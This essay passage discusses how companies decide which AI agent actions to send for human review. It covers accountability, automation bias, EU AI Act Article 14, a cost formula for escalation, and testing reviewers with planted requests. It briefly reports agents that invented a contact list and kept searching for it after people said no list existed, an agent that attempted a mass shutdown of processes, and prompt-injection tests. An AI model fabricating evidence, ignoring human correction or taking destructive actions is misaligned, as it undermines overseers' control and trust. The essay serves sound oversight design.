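A reviewer adds protection when they know something the automated checks don't, or when people shouldn't leave the decision to a program. Most actions agents propose meet neither condition, so a company has to choose which ones to send to a person.

### The case for human decision

If a person's decision destroys a customer's data, the customer can ask that person to explain it, and an employer or a court can hold them responsible. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities may also be temporary. Some person or organisation therefore has to answer for what each agent does.

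People also know things that nobody has entered into the system. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment were organising an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to find the list, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, people repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the search went on for four days until one of those people used their authority to stop it.

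Some decisions depend on values that people disagree about. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to do it. A scientist who asks an agent to remove outliers also lets it decide which measurements count as errors, and other scientists may dispute that choice. Similarly, a storage company that erases the files of customers who have stopped paying weighs its costs against their interests. More data about the files won't settle how to balance the two, and the customers can reasonably expect to argue with a person about it.

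A person may also recognize a situation nobody planned for, as when someone stopped the fighters at Volk Field from taking off on a false signal. Dividing work by what people and machines each do best is an old idea. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, cites a 1951 list of these strengths by the psychologist Paul Fitts. But someone who is good at judging unusual cases may miss one after two hours of approving routine requests.

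### How approval can excuse a bad system

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and found evidence that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency or vendor can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm. Green proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

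Green's argument is strongest against systems that would be unacceptable without a reviewer. If a company would not run its agents without human approval, it needs evidence that its reviewers catch dangerous actions. It needs less evidence if other safeguards already make the system acceptable.

The reviewer may also take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation rather than the car's occupants. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of an important water level and had to infer it from a misleading tank reading. Newspapers nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to human error.

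Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators described several causes, including the feedback the aircraft gave its crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a badly designed handover can look like the pilot's failure alone.

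People did not blame the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine had indicated to the operators that it had not delivered the dose. Elish adds that the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She chose her cases to explain an idea, so they don't show how often operators take unfair blame. The operators and pilots in the first two cases also made serious mistakes.

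An approval log makes this kind of blame easy to assign because it records a name and a time next to the harmful action. In the fictional case of volume 12, the log would show that the reviewer approved the deletion, but not that the screen had left out the migration. It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for approvals they had the information, time and authority to refuse. The screen's designers are responsible for what it leaves out, and managers are responsible for setting an impossible workload.

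### What the law and official guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

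Article 14 also requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency called automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, because people often trust machines even after being warned not to. The Straits Times column mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

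Most of Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system and step in, but not that they approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

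"Separately" means that the second person checks without knowing the first person's answer. Even then, both reviewers may accept the same wrong match if the picture is poor.

These duties have not started yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

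Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. For example, a checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, and an experiment can test whether anyone presses it in time.

The Australian government's guidance on systems of several agents, the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, offers options and does not prescribe controls. Its main distinction is between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. A company's reviewer can stop any agent in the first setting but can't stop another organisation's agent in the other two, where the last good moment to refuse an action is before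 money or data leaves the company.

Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. They would keep human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or new, that reach outside the organisation, or that the system has little confidence in.

### Criteria for escalation

Before escalating an action, a company should also ask whether the reviewer has enough time and can find out anything that the automated checks missed. Review is worth its cost if:

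p × c × L > cost of the review + cost of waiting + expected cost of false alarms

Here p is the chance that the action is dangerous given that the automated checks allowed it, c is the share of these dangerous actions that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo the action. Severity and reversibility determine L, and uncertainty about the action determines p. The value of c depends largely on how much time and extra information the reviewer has.

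The company has to estimate c from dangerous actions that its checks let through, because the reviewer would have to catch those. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught only about 5% of such actions. The company also has to consider what other agents are doing when it estimates L, since an otherwise harmless deletion is serious if another agent has just deleted the only other copy.

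Consider three actions at the storage company:

| | Move an unused volume to cheaper storage | Erase a former customer's last copy | Suspend an agent that is rapidly erasing volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a mistake | Slower access to files | Permanent loss of data | A few minutes of delayed cleanup |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, within an hour | No | Yes, at once |
| Main uncertainty | Whether anyone will open the files soon | Whether anyone still needs the data | Whether the erasures are planned work |
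| Time to decide | Days | Weeks | Seconds |
| What a reviewer could add | Very little | An answer from the customer or the legal department | Nothing in time |
| Who decides | An automated check | A person, after the checks | An automated check, with a person deciding when to resume |

Suppose that one move in 1,000 is a mistake, that each mistake costs $50, and that the reviewer would catch 75% of them. A review then saves about 4 cents on average. At the earlier price of $4 per review, the company would lose money on average.

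Now suppose that one erasure in 200 would destroy data worth $200,000 to someone, an average loss of $1,000 per erasure. Half an hour of a reviewer's time costs $30, and a reviewer who telephones the customer and catches 75% of the mistakes saves an average of $750. A reviewer who caught only 5% would still save $50, so adding that reviewer can be justified on cost, but it would be foolish to rely on them because 95% of the expected loss would remain.

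The third action is different because waiting is more dangerous than acting. If the agent erases 200 volumes a minute, it could erase 600 during a three-minute review, while a mistaken suspension would do very little harm. Companies should generally not require approval to stop an agent. However, some stops are dangerous, such as halting a migration halfway through, so engineers need to design a safe way to stop in advance.

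More actions may pass this test than the reviewers can handle, and in Turan's model, escalating every action let more dangerous ones through than escalating about two thirds. The company can then prioritize the actions with the highest p × c × L per minute of review. The formula helps little when people disagree about how bad a loss would be. When they do, someone with the authority to settle the question should set a rule in advance, such as one for how long to keep the files of customers who have stopped paying, and reviewers should see only the exceptions.

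For a few actions, clicking to approve may be too easy. Anthropic designed Claude Code's automated check never to allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Typing a command takes more thought than clicking to accept one, although a user in a hurry can still switch the protection off.

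### Approving a plan or each step

Requiring a person to approve every step often interrupts safe work. If a job has 40 safe steps and the reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% (1 − 0.95^40), assuming independent decisions. A reviewer with the same false alarm rate who judged only the plan would wrongly stop 5% of safe jobs. Claude Code users also reject plans much more often than single commands.

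A plan can also show how steps fit together. A reviewer who reads "Detach 400 volumes on Monday and reattach them by Friday" can tell that some detached volumes are still in use, which they couldn't tell from a request to detach one volume. But to notice a conflict between the migration agent and the cleanup agent, the reviewer would have to see both agents' plans. If a different person reviewed each plan, both could approve and the conflict would remain.

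Plan approval can fail because an agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. Passi and Singh describe gaps between the user's goal and the agent's plan, and between the plan and what the agent does. Failures can occur at either gap. A plan to "delete unused volumes" may also be too vague to show that the agent counts every detached volume as unused.

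A program should enforce an approved plan as a set of limits. If the plan covers 400 named volumes, the platform should block the agent from acting on any others. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authority at each privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a change in circumstances. A program can make this check at every step and return the job to the reviewer if the agent departs from the plan or reaches a critical action.

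Reviewers can also judge a batch of finished work before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. The reviewer then sees what the agent did rather than what it intended to do. This works only if the changes stay in a test copy until the reviewer accepts them, so it suits code and documents better than payments.

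### Helping reviewers decide well

A reviewer needs to see what other components are doing. Reid and colleagues propose a diagram of how information flows between agents, and a readable summary of each handoff that gives its objective, sender, recipient and task. For a single decision, less information may be better. For volume 12, one line stating that the migration agent had locked the volume until Friday would have been enough.

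Better displays do not always lead to better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found this with a display that relied partly on the agent's own account of its work. Information about the system's state should come from the platform's records where possible, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably describe it wrongly too.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it does not influence them. Another method is to ask reviewers what assumption their approval rests on. They could still answer without thinking, for example by typing "looks fine" every time. A specific question such as "Who confirmed that the customer no longer needs this data, and when?" is harder to answer without checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that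 reduce over-reliance, which is a good reason to save these questions for critical actions.

Breaks and rotation between tasks should help with fatigue, but a reviewer who changes tasks every hour has to become familiar with the system again each time. Companies could let shifts overlap so that the person leaving can explain what is under way.

Practicing without automation is meant to preserve the skills reviewers need. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to the Straits Times column. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had substantial experience only in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish notes that some accounts treat lost skill as a main reason the pilots did not recover the aircraft. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people. Each week, the storage company's reviewers could decide for themselves whether ten volumes are safe to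 delete, then compare their answers with the cleanup agent's. Nobody in these sources has measured how much practice is enough.

Reviewers also need to be free to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an action going ahead should review it, and that organizations remove targets that reward reviewers for approving more work.

### Testing whether review works

Planting dangerous requests is the most direct way to measure the miss rate, provided that approving one causes no harm. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. The storage company could plant requests that repeat the volume 12 accident. To test whether reviewers notice emergent unsafe actions, it could also plant pairs of deletions that are safe separately but together would destroy the last copy of a file.

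A few planted cases are not enough to estimate reviewers' miss rate precisely. If reviewers miss 5 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the true miss rate runs from about 11% to 47%. If they miss 25 of 100, it runs from about 18% to 34%. A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted cases could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

Suppose ten reviewers together handle 1,200 requests in an eight-hour shift, and 1% of the requests are planted. The team will see 100 planted requests in a little over eight shifts, but each reviewer will need about 83 shifts to see that many. The company can therefore find out fairly quickly whether its review process works, but it should be slow to judge individual reviewers on their results.

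Reid and colleagues propose comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time and resources, which can help explain why they miss cases. If reviewers miss 60% of planted cases at the normal pace and 10% with more time, the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests. If they still miss 55% with more time, they probably lack information or knowledge, and hiring more people would help little.

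Another test is to ask reviewers to explain what happened in a finished piece of work, why it happened, and where they could have intervened. This checks whether they understand how the agents interact, since a reviewer can correctly refuse an action without understanding this.

A company can also look for warning signs in ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving the same share, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But this is surveillance of employees, and managers could use it to rate them. Reviewers who know someone is timing them may also leave requests open longer.

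### Redesigning review or removing routine approvals

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should treat the needs of the person overseeing agents as seriously as the agents' abilities. They say "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of automation weakens the attention and skill that review requires. They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train agents on users' approvals, since a tired user who approves any confident summary teaches the agent to write confident summaries.

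Earlier research on automation supports the claim about skill and attention, but the evidence on AI is newer and less direct. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that people writing essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't show it happening. It also reports no test of the full set of remedies on people who oversee agents.

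Anthropic recommends sending routine approvals to an automated check and having people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its experiment with planted commands supports the first part of this advice. Anthropic also describes dangerous actions that the check stopped during the company's own work, including an attempt to shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units. These examples show that the check is useful, but not how often it fails.

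Another of Anthropic's results is better evidence about its models than about the automated check. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other content could make agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which would mean less than one success in 720 attempts.

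Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both treat expert attention as scarce, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement. They disagree mainly about what happens to people who no longer see routine work. With fewer requests, people should be more alert for an important one, but they may also know less about the system when that request arrives, like pilots who take over after hours on autopilot.

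An experiment could measure which effect is larger. For several months, one group of reviewers would be asked to approve every action, a second only high-stakes actions, and a third only high-stakes actions while regularly practising the routine work. Researchers would then plant the same dangerous high-stakes requests in all three groups and compare the miss rates. Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues report such a comparison. Until someone makes it, the third arrangement is probably best for critical actions, because it reduces requests while keeping reviewers familiar with the routine work.
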